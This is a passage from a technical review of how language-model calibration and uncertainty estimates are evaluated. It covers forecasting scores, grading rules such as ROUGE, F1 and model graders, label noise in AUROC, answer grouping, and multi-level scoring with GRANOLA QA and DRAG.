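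Even so, wrong references are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 30% of them were so wrong that a perfectly calibrated model always missed them, that model's coverage would be 63% at the 90% level, 66.5% at the 95% level and 69% at the 99% level. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. Chance typically shifts a result on 500 questions by about 2 points, so 59% at the 95% level is much too low to fit. Grading errors also wouldn't explain why the model barely widened its intervals at higher confidence levels.

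The interval score magnifies these errors. At the 99% level, α is 0.01, so the score adds 200 points for each power of ten between the interval and the reference answer. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and lay one power of ten outside otherwise good intervals, they would add 10 points to the average score, which was 238 for GPT-4o mini.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that measures how far a model's intervals miss on one set of questions and widens them accordingly on another. Coverage came close to the stated level for all the main models, and the interval score at the 99% level fell by 59% on average. However, the method fits the intervals to the stored reference answers and will widen them to cover any wrong answers too, so its success doesn't show that the references are reliable.

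The evidence that the models in the study were overconfident is fairly strong, but they were small, inexpensive models that developers have since replaced. Good coverage on rough estimates would also not guarantee good coverage on forecasts, where the uncertainty is about future events rather than facts the model might have learned.

### Bots and professional forecasters

By mid-2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In the most recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points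 in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

The points come from a comparison of log scores. On a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for the outcome}}{\text{professionals' probability for the outcome}}$$

A gap of 0.26 points means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% higher in relative terms, for example 50.13% instead of 50%. The 20-point gap in 2025 corresponds to a probability about 22% higher, for example 61% instead of 50%.

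The summer gap is far too small to show who is better. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about ±6 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking.

Scoring choices could easily reverse a gap this small. Suppose the bots give an event a 0.1% chance, the professionals give it 1%, and it happens. The bots score 230 points lower than the professionals on that question, or 2.3 points per question in a tournament of 100. If the platform's minimum forecast were 1% instead of 0.1%, the two would score the same. Under the Brier score, the difference would be only 0.018, while an uninformed forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

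The overall result also depends on the mix of question types. In the spring tournament, the bots trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice, but led by 3.47 on continuous numeric questions. Without numeric questions, the professionals' overall lead would have been about 2.8 points instead of 1.25. Numeric questions were also the ones where the software rejected very bad forecasts. Only 21 questions were continuous numeric ones, too few to show that the bots' lead on them was real.

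Combining the bots' forecasts into a team forecast reduces the effect of many errors in reading individual forecasts. In spring, the team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, so one misread percentage would hardly change it. For numeric questions, the organizers averaged the members' distributions. If one bot in ten put its whole forecast in the wrong place, the team's density at the outcome would fall by about a tenth, lowering its score on that question by roughly 5 points. The choice of bots for the team matters much more. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals in summer.

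The bots' improvement since 2025 is much harder to attribute to scoring. A gap of 20 points per question would require about nine misses like the one above in every 100 questions. But the log score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so two teams with nearly equal scores may still differ in calibration.

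## Text-matching rules in tests of uncertainty methods

Forecasting benchmarks score a probability that the model reports. Researchers who study uncertainty methods often compute an uncertainty score instead, using the model's token probabilities, its internal activations or the spread of its repeated answers. They then test whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones, which also requires marking every answer right or wrong.

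*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty methods. In 61 of them, software graded the answers, and only 14 of those checked the software against human judgments. Model graders were the most common, but only 26 papers used them.

### Ranking is not calibration

The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right answer has the lower uncertainty score *u*:

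$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid i \text{ right},\ j \text{ wrong})$$

Tied pairs count as half. If three right answers score 1, 2 and 5 and two wrong answers score 4 and 6, the right answer has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A useless method gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are right, it is overconfident by 35 points on average. A model that states 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, treats ranking and calibration as separate goals. A faulty matching rule can distort the measurement of either one without affecting the other.

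### One verbose answer and three cut-offs

Many matching rules count shared words. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarization, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference answer, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the model's answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A similar F1 rule from SQuAD, a reading test, ignores word order.

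Embedding rules, such as BERTScore, use a neural network to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. AlignScore uses a small model trained to judge whether two texts agree on the facts. All these rules produce a score on a scale, so researchers must choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as right. A prompted model grader doesn't need a cut-off because it answers yes or no.

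Santilli and colleagues list the cut-offs used in earlier papers, including 0.3 for the SQuAD rule, 0.9 for one embedding rule and values from 0.1 to 1.0 for ROUGE. The record of past choices is itself unclear, since their list gives 0.5 as the ROUGE-L cut-off in a well-known 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, while *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty research, gives 0.3 for the same paper.

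The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 can decide the verdict. In an example from Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the reference answer is "EPA" and the model wrote "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". One of its four words matches, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

The answer is right at a cut-off of 0.3 and wrong at 0.5. More generally, if a right answer of *n* words contains the whole reference answer of *r* words, its F1 is 2*r*/(*n* + *r*). With a one-word reference, this sets a maximum length for a right answer:

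| Cut-off | Longest right answer that still passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words |
| 0.1 | 19 words |

A lower cut-off accepts more wrong answers. If the reference is "John Adams", the answer "John Quincy Adams" names a different president but has an F1 of 0.8, twice the score of the correct answer about the EPA. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but it would also accept "John Quincy Adams", or a response that listed several guesses including the right one.

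ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks for matching runs of up to four words. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that widely used versions of these rules return zero whenever either text is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four words for BLEU. Most reference answers in the datasets they studied have only one or two words. ROUGE-2 would therefore mark the answer "Paris" wrong even when the reference answer is also "Paris".

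### How answer length favours some methods

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the matching rule affects comparisons between uncertainty methods. They ran eight methods on four small models (about 7 billion parameters each) and four question sets, and graded the answers with seven matching rules. The prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, so a right answer was usually longer than its reference. Changing the rule changed both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods.

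Four people rated each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, to help determine which rules to trust. The prompted grader and AlignScore agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires the answer to contain every word of the reference. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was fairly stable across these three rules. For ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding rules, agreement with the raters depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

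They trace much of the disagreement to answer length. One simple uncertainty method uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.73, and one of 15 tokens has a probability of 0.21. The longer answer looks much more uncertain, even though its tokens are just as probable. Perplexity, another method, averages over the tokens, so it gives both answers the same score.

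The F1 rule also penalizes length, so it tends to mark wrong the very answers that the first method calls uncertain. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. Length then carries no information about correctness, and a method that uses only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the F1 rule rejects every long answer and makes no other mistakes. All 70 answers it accepts are short, while 100 of the 130 it rejects are long. The length-based method's AUROC rises to

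$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 30 \times 0.5}{130} \approx 0.88$$

By contrast, a method that ignores length might have a true AUROC of 0.75. Of the 130 rejected answers, 60 are wrong, and the method still separates these from the accepted answers with an AUROC of 0.75. The other 70 are right, and the method can't tell them apart from the accepted ones.

| Verdicts | AUROC, length only | AUROC, method that ignores length | Accuracy |
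|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 0.75 | 70% |
| F1 rule | 0.88 | 0.62 | 35% |

The rule makes the useless method look much better than the useful one and halves the measured accuracy, from 70% to 35%. If the model had stated 70% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated but would appear overconfident by 35 points.

The real results show the same pattern in a milder form. As baselines, Santilli and colleagues scored answers by length alone, measured in tokens and in characters. Both baselines were competitive under the word-overlap and embedding rules but came last under the model graders. This is good evidence of a grading artefact, at least for short factual questions and small models.

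Answer length may still help identify wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that word-overlap rules exaggerate how well methods detect false statements, and that every method did much worse under a model grader checked against human judgments. But it recommends answer length as a simple and effective warning sign. A model may well give longer answers when it lacks the relevant information. To test this on a given dataset, researchers need to check whether the long answers are actually wrong, using a grading method that doesn't penalize length.

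Other features of an answer could cause the same problem. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual vocabulary could, because it may both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. If a model states its confidence in words, its writing style could affect both the confidence it states and how a model grader scores the answer.

### Choosing the rule that suits a method

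Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance just by choosing the matching rule. They compared 14 methods on several question-answering tests and counted how often each ranked among the top three. They did this with AUROC averaged over several model graders, and again with whichever rule and settings suited the method best:

| Method | In top three, average of graders | In top three, most favourable rule |
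|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning, and was the only one of the 14 methods that gained nothing from a favourable rule.

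These are the largest gains available from the rules tested, and nothing suggests that researchers usually go this far. But a researcher who tries three common rules and reports the one with the clearest result could unintentionally get part of the same gain. Choosing the rule and its cut-off before running the experiment would prevent this.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several model graders with different prompts, calculating AUROC for each, and averaging the results. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the result reached 0.04, a 95% margin of about ±0.08, which is large enough to change the order of many methods. Using four graders halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the grading for their experiments cost only about $40.

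The spread would have halved whatever the graders' results, because it was estimated by averaging results drawn at random, and the average of four random draws always varies half as much as a single draw. The experiment therefore shows how much the graders disagree with one another, but not how close their average is to the truth. If all the graders accept the same wrong answer, averaging won't correct it.

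### Flipping a tenth of the labels

Even with a perfectly neutral grader, random mistakes push AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for the case where each verdict has the same probability *p* of being flipped:

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \text{true AUROC} \times (1 - 2p) + p$$

With a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of the labels flipped, this gives 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

However, their derivation assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A more general result follows from the analysis by Santilli and colleagues. Let α be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and β the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores,

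$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(\alpha + \beta - 1)$$

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 10% of labels flipped, α and β are both 0.9, and the measured AUROC is again 0.74. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, flipping 10% of the labels in each group leaves 180 answers labeled wrong: 90 that are actually right and 90 of the 100 that are actually wrong. β is therefore only 0.5, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65.

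Many real tests are this unbalanced. The table uses accuracies that Ielanskyi and colleagues report for versions of Llama-3 8B. The last two columns are calculated, again with 10% of labels flipped and a true AUROC of 0.80. The final column also assumes that the model's average confidence equals its true accuracy:

| Test | True accuracy | Measured AUROC | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
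| CoQA (base model) | 54% | 0.74 | 0.8 points |
| TriviaQA (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 0.72 | 4.8 points |
| SQuAD (instruction-tuned) | 94% | 0.61 | 8.8 points |

A method that works equally well on all three tests would look much weaker on the easiest one. Within a single test, random flips pull every method's score towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on average the methods' ranking stays the same.

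Calibration has no such protection. For a calibrated group of answers with 90% confidence, flipping 10% of the correctness labels lowers measured accuracy to 82%. For a group with 10% confidence, it raises measured accuracy to 18%. The model therefore looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence. In the CoQA row, errors of this kind largely cancel in the average gap, so a figure of 0.8 points could hide a much larger expected calibration error.

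### What model graders get wrong

Model graders are usually better than word-overlap scores at judging short answers. Ho and colleagues had people judge eight models' answers to reading questions. The verdicts of their best grader, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human judgments, compared with 0.40 for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.22 for exact match.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. In the human-checked sample, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched the reference exactly, although the same model scored between 34% and 61% by exact match on the full datasets. The sample therefore seems to contain too many answers that exact match rejects. Ho and colleagues also discarded 39 of the 200 questions they sampled, most or all of them because the reference answer was wrong, a problem that better grading can't fix.

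The average correlation also depended on the grader, at 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for a small Mistral model. Even for the best grader, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model had written the answers. If a grader grades one model's style of answer less accurately than another's, a comparison of the models' calibration will partly reflect the grader's errors.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), which studies whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty, reports that a hand check of 100 outputs found just one grading error, on a long paraphrase. But the grader had judged only some of those outputs, and the prompts required exactly one boxed final answer, which makes grading easier.

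Open-ended tasks are much harder to grade. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried model graders on COLLIE, a test in which the model must write text that meets fixed constraints, such as a word count, that software can check exactly. A good response may share nothing with the stored example except meeting the constraints, and graders told to look for the same meaning handled such responses badly. Only the largest graders, with a reworded prompt, ranked the uncertainty methods in anything like the order the exact check gave.

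Santilli and colleagues warn of a more serious problem when the same language model is both the grader and part of the uncertainty method. Suppose the model wrongly treats "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" as the same person. When it groups repeated answers by meaning, it puts both names in one group and reports high confidence. As the grader, it then accepts the wrong name. The wrong answer is therefore scored as correct with high confidence, which makes both AUROC and calibration look better than they are.

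Ho and colleagues checked reading questions for a simpler bias, graders favouring their own answers, and didn't find it. But a grader that doesn't favour its own answers can still share a misunderstanding with the answering model.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, show how strongly results can depend on using the same grader twice. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They measured the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is chance. On long answers to medical research questions, the results were:

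| Source of training labels | PRR, judged by AlignScore | PRR, judged by model grader |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Model grader | −0.08 | 0.69 |

The probe trained on the grader's labels performs very well when that grader judges the answers, but worse than chance when AlignScore does. The probe may have learned something about correctness that AlignScore misses, or it may have learned the grader's systematic errors. Telling which would require human judgments of those answers.

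Using different graders for training and test labels reduces the risk. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) used a Qwen model to label its training data and a Llama model to label its test data. This prevents a method from scoring well just by learning the quirks of one grader, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both graders make.

### The 2026 human check

Stacey and colleagues also compared four matching rules with human preferences. One of the researchers looked at pairs of answers and decided which was better, without seeing the rules' scores. They kept 50 pairs from each of three datasets and left out pairs where neither answer was better. Each figure below is the share of pairs where the rule agreed with the person minus the share where it disagreed, and ties count as neither:

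| Rule | SciQ (short answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Model grader | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

ROUGE-L did about as well as the model grader, which seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues. The results probably differ because this check used no cut-off. The verbose answer about the EPA scores 0.4 and a completely wrong answer scores 0, so ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would mark both wrong. The models' answers may also have been shorter here.

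Stacey and colleagues describe this small test as a sanity check. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the model grader on summaries runs from 0.30 to 0.74, which is too wide to distinguish the grader from ROUGE-L or AlignScore. The test does show that exact match is a poor choice for short answers on SciQ and useless for summaries.

PRR can use a score of 0.4 directly, so researchers who only want to rank answers don't need a cut-off. The cut-off remains a problem for calibration tests, which need it because "80% confident" has to refer to an event that either happens or doesn't.

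### Grouping answers by meaning

When researchers measure confidence by repeating a question, they need to decide which responses count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues, who define calibration relative to a way of sorting responses into groups, make this choice explicit. Let *B*(*z*) be the group of response *z* to question *q*. The model's confidence is the total probability of its largest group:

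$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid q)$$

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question. For factual questions, a Qwen model reduced full-sentence responses to short answers and then judged which answers had the same meaning, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" formed one group. The answer counts as right if the reference answer falls in the same group.

A coarser grouping merges groups and adds their probabilities together, so the largest group can grow but never shrink. Accuracy usually rises too, because more responses fall into the reference answer's group. Suppose a model's most common response to each question has a probability of 40%, other wordings of the same city add 25%, and other cities in the same state add 20%. If the model is calibrated under every grouping, the figures are:

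| Grouping | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Same city | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Same state | 85% | 85% | 0 |

The rise in accuracy is an average and doesn't hold for every question. If a model outputs "Seattle" 40% of the time, "Portland, Oregon" 35% and "Eugene, Oregon" 25%, and Seattle is right, grouping by city gives the right answer with 40% confidence, while grouping by state gives a wrong one, Oregon, with 60%.

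The gaps are zero only because each row groups answers the same way for confidence and for grading. SimpleQA's repeated-sampling test measures confidence by grouping identical text, but its model grader accepts any wording of the correct answer. That mismatch would make the calibrated model look underconfident by 25 points. Grouping by meaning but grading by exact match would give 65% confidence and 40% accuracy, so the same model would look overconfident by 25 points.

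Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the mismatch by applying the same grouping to the reference answer. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, they found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but they used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers and don't require grouping free text.

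Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to their training. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should remove an error this easy to correct, provided the model can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. It often can't if it must first work through a mathematics problem, and base models were indeed poorly calibrated when they reasoned at length.

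They were underconfident in that setting, partly because only the model's most common answer to each question was graded. For school mathematics problems, that answer was almost always right, even when many individual responses were wrong. Confidence was measured as the share of responses that gave the answer, which was lower than the rate at which the answer was correct.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes another way to grade repeated responses, in which the grader marks all 20 and the question gets the majority verdict. Suppose 8 of the 20 give the right answer and the other 12 give 12 different wrong ones. The largest group has a confidence of 40%. Over many questions like this, three ways of grading produce three different conclusions:

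| What gets the grade | Accuracy | Apparent calibration at 40% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 100% | underconfident by 60 points |
| The majority verdict on all 20 responses | 0% | overconfident by 40 points |
| One response chosen at random | 40% | calibrated |

None of the rows involves a matching error. A published calibration figure for repeated answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they grouped the responses and which answer they graded.

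Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a grouping is sensible. If a faulty grouping model put every possible answer in one group, confidence and accuracy would both be 100% on every question, so calibration would be perfect even though the confidence scores were worthless.

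## Scoring answers by how specific they are

A model may be able to give the year of a person's birth but not the day. If it answers "1958" and the reference answer is a full date, most harnesses mark it wrong. Accepted ranges, like those in SimpleQA Verified, reduce this problem for numbers, but names, places and dates need reference answers at several levels of detail.

### Exact answers and ranked confidence in 2002

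TREC, a conference run by the US standards institute NIST, held a yearly contest for question-answering systems. Voorhees describes two changes made in 2002 in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*. Systems had to return only the answer, whereas earlier contests had accepted a snippet of text containing it. They also had to rank the questions by their confidence in each answer.

NIST's assessors labelled an answer "inexact" if it was right but had too much or too little text, and an inexact answer earned no more than a wrong one. The new measure, the confidence-weighted score, was

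$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{R_i}{i}$$

where Q is the number of questions and R_i the number of right answers among the i most confident ones. The top-ranked answer counts in every term of the sum, so the exactness rule cost a system most where it was most confident. Suppose a system finds the answers to three questions but writes one of them inexactly. It scores 0.89 if that answer is ranked last and 0.39 if it is ranked first. On a test of 500 questions, an inexact answer in first place costs about 3,400 times as much as one in last place.

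The score depends only on the order of the answers and on how many are right, so, like AUROC, it can't show whether a system's confidence is too high. But a system that gave correct facts with high confidence and often misplaced the start or end of an answer would score like one whose confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Reference answers from fine to coarse

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes giving credit for correct answers at any level of detail. Its method, GRANOLA QA ("granularity of labels"), stores an ordered list of reference answers for each question. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the first level is "Barbican Centre" or "The Barbican", the second could be "London" and the third "UK".

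The harness finds the most specific level that matches the model's answer and computes two scores. Accuracy is 1 if any level matches and 0 if none does. Informativeness depends on the level *i* of the match:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

An answer that matches no level scores 0. The parameter λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. With λ = 0.5, answers at the first three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

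Yona and colleagues built their test set from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions generated from the public database Wikidata. They kept 16 of its question types and left out those whose answers were already coarse, such as which continent a place is in. For each remaining question, they looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the people, places or things in the question and the answer, then had Google's PaLM 2-L model use these descriptions to write coarser answers.

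The lookup could find the wrong entry, because in about 30% of cases a name matched several in Wikidata. "Berlin", for example, matches the German capital and towns in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. The researchers took the entry with the lowest number and had a model flag descriptions that didn't fit the question. For a question about the author of the novel *Enduring Love*, the lookup had found the film. This check removed 1,409 questions. After further cleaning, the set had 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 reference answers each.

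Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions and their 358 answers by hand and found every answer correct. But 6% of the cases had an answer too trivial to deserve credit, such as "a music label" when the question asks which music label represents a singer. Another 9% had levels in the wrong order, such as "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah". The lists are therefore reliable for judging whether an answer is correct, but less reliable for judging how specific it is.

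### Two findings about PaLM 2

The same paper introduced Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG, a way to make a model's answers only as specific as its knowledge. The model answers a question several times, with some randomness. A model is then prompted for the most specific answer consistent with all the responses, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. In one example, ChatGPT gave an economist's birth date as March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The true date is December 1, 1958. DRAG would reduce the three wrong answers to "1958", which is right.

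With DRAG, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher under multi-level scoring, which accepts a correct answer at any listed level of detail, than under strict scoring, which accepts only the most specific reference answer. With ordinary decoding, where the model gives its single most likely response, the difference was only about 5 points. Under ordinary decoding, 50.5% of PaLM 2-L's answers were wrong by strict scoring and 44.9% were still wrong by multi-level scoring, so strict scoring created only about one in nine of the apparent errors. In most of the others, the model had given a specific answer that was false.

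The 20 points compare two ways of scoring DRAG's answers, and the improvement over ordinary decoding is smaller. Approximate figures for the smaller PaLM 2-M, with the first row calculated from the others, are:

| Outcome | Ordinary decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the most specific level | 45% | 37% |
| Right at a coarser level | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong | 50% | 36% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 7% |

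DRAG raises the share of right answers from 50% to 57% under multi-level scoring but lowers it from 45% to 37% under strict scoring. A developer who relied on a strict benchmark would reject DRAG, even though it cuts the number of false answers by more than a quarter.

Strict scoring may also have encouraged the false precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards a bluff such as "September 30" over an honest "Sometime in autumn", and that developers tune their models to do well on tests graded this way. The PaLM 2 results can't test this explanation of how models acquire the habit, because they come only from re-scoring finished models' answers.

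As the people and things in the questions became less well known, strict accuracy fell steeply, while DRAG's multi-level accuracy levelled off. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models have coarse knowledge of rare subjects, but point out that coarse answers are also easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Such guesses don't harm calibration as long as the stated confidence matches how often they are correct.

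### Newer models

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, adapted DRAG to long answers and ran it on five newer models, including GPT-5.2. They compared it with their own method, which makes individual claims less specific, at settings where both retained the same amount of information. DRAG's answers had a higher share of unsupported claims, by an average of 16 points on biographies and 26 points on other subjects. Merging whole texts is much harder than merging short answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well DRAG works on short answers, its original use.

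Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, split answers by GPT-5.4 into 11,705 claims and wrote one coarser version of each. The evidence supported 92.3% of the original claims, leaving about 900 unsupported. They also report how many claims would remain after an ideal editor kept every supported claim, replaced each unsupported one with its coarser version if that was supported, and deleted the rest. That number implies that only about 250 of the 900 had a supported coarser version. So for this newer model too, most unsupported claims had problems beyond a single excess detail.

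### Ten birth dates

Multi-level scoring affects calibration much more when a model does give coarse answers. Suppose a model answers ten birth-date questions with only the year, states 90% confidence each time, and gets nine years right. Each question has three reference answers: the full date, the month and year, and the year.

| Scoring | Accuracy | Apparent overconfidence | Average informativeness (λ = 0.5) |
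|---|---|---|---|
| Full date only | 0% | 90 points | 0 |
| Any level | 90% | 0 points | 0.33 |

The informativeness is 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.33, because the year is the third level. The scoring rule causes the entire 90-point gap, provided the question left the level of detail open. If the question had asked for the exact day, "1958" would not have answered it.

A model's confidence is its estimated chance of being right, so it has to be compared with accuracy and not with informativeness, which measures how useful an answer is. If a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a harness that treated its informativeness score of 0.33 as the share of right answers would report 57 points of overconfidence.

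The correction is small for models that nearly always give specific answers. If PaLM 2-L had stated a confidence equal to its multi-level accuracy, strict scoring would have made it look overconfident by 5.6 points.

### What a coarser answer is worth

The choice of λ doesn't affect calibration, but it can change which of two calibrated models scores higher on informativeness. Suppose a second model always gives a full date and is right 45% of the time, so its informativeness is 0.45 for any λ. The model that gives only years scores 0.60 with λ = 0.2 and 0.33 with λ = 0.5. The two models tie when λ is about 0.35, and the questions give no basis for choosing a value of λ.

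DRAG's reported advantage also depends on λ. Yona and colleagues found that it improved both informativeness and accuracy. In the table for PaLM 2-M, DRAG loses about 8 points of fully specific answers and gains 15 points of coarser ones. If all the coarser answers matched at the second level, DRAG would score higher only with λ below about 0.6.

Another problem is that the formula counts levels but ignores how much information is lost between them. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the first level is "Westcliff-on-Sea" and the second is "Essex". For the child of August von Hayek, the first is "Friedrich Hayek" and the second is "an economist". "Essex" and "an economist" earn the same credit, though "Essex" narrows down the answer far more.

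Goren and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much a claim narrows the possibilities:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of entities that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of entities of that type})}$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so the less specific claim keeps about 70% of the information. This scoring method replaces an arbitrary λ with a count, but the count depends on whom Wikidata includes.

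Huang and colleagues give every coarser claim a weight of 0.6 and subtract a full point for each unsupported claim. Their editing method scored 0.913 on this measure, compared with 0.846 for GPT-5.4's unedited answers and 0.902 for deleting doubtful claims. Judging by their published totals, the method made only about 260 claims coarser. With the same edits, it would still beat deletion at any weight above roughly 0.1. The weight is arbitrary, but it matters little here because most of the improvement comes from deletion.

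### Wrong details and empty answers

GRANOLA QA counts a match if the word-overlap F1 between the answer and a reference exceeds a threshold, for which Yona and colleagues give no value. Suppose the model answers "March 22, 1958" for the economist whose birth date is December 1, 1958:

| Reference answer | Words in common | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 1958 | 1958 | 0.33 |
| December 1958 | 1958 | 0.40 |
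| 1958 | 1958 | 0.50 |

With a threshold below 0.5, the wrong date matches the right year. The paper's threshold seems to have been 0.40 or lower, since its examples of accepted answers include "London" for "London Borough of Sutton", which has an F1 of 0.40. At that setting, the wrong date would also match "December 1958" and earn credit despite having the wrong month.

If the model in the birth-date example had given ten wrong full dates, nine of them with the right year, still at 90% confidence, it would appear perfectly calibrated under this rule, even though its true overconfidence would be 90 points.

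None of the 16 question types has a date as its answer, but the same problem occurs with places. "Colchester, Essex" is the wrong birthplace for Fiona Lewis, yet its F1 with the second-level answer "Essex" is 0.67. Some of PaLM 2-L's 5.6-point gain may come from crediting wrong answers like this one, in which case strict scoring accounted for even fewer of its errors. A grader could prevent this by also checking that nothing in the answer contradicts the most specific reference.

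Replacing word overlap with a general measure of similarity would not help. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare answers with only the most specific reference answer. Its scores averaged 0.28 for answers that were right at a coarser level and 0.26 for answers that were wrong at every level.

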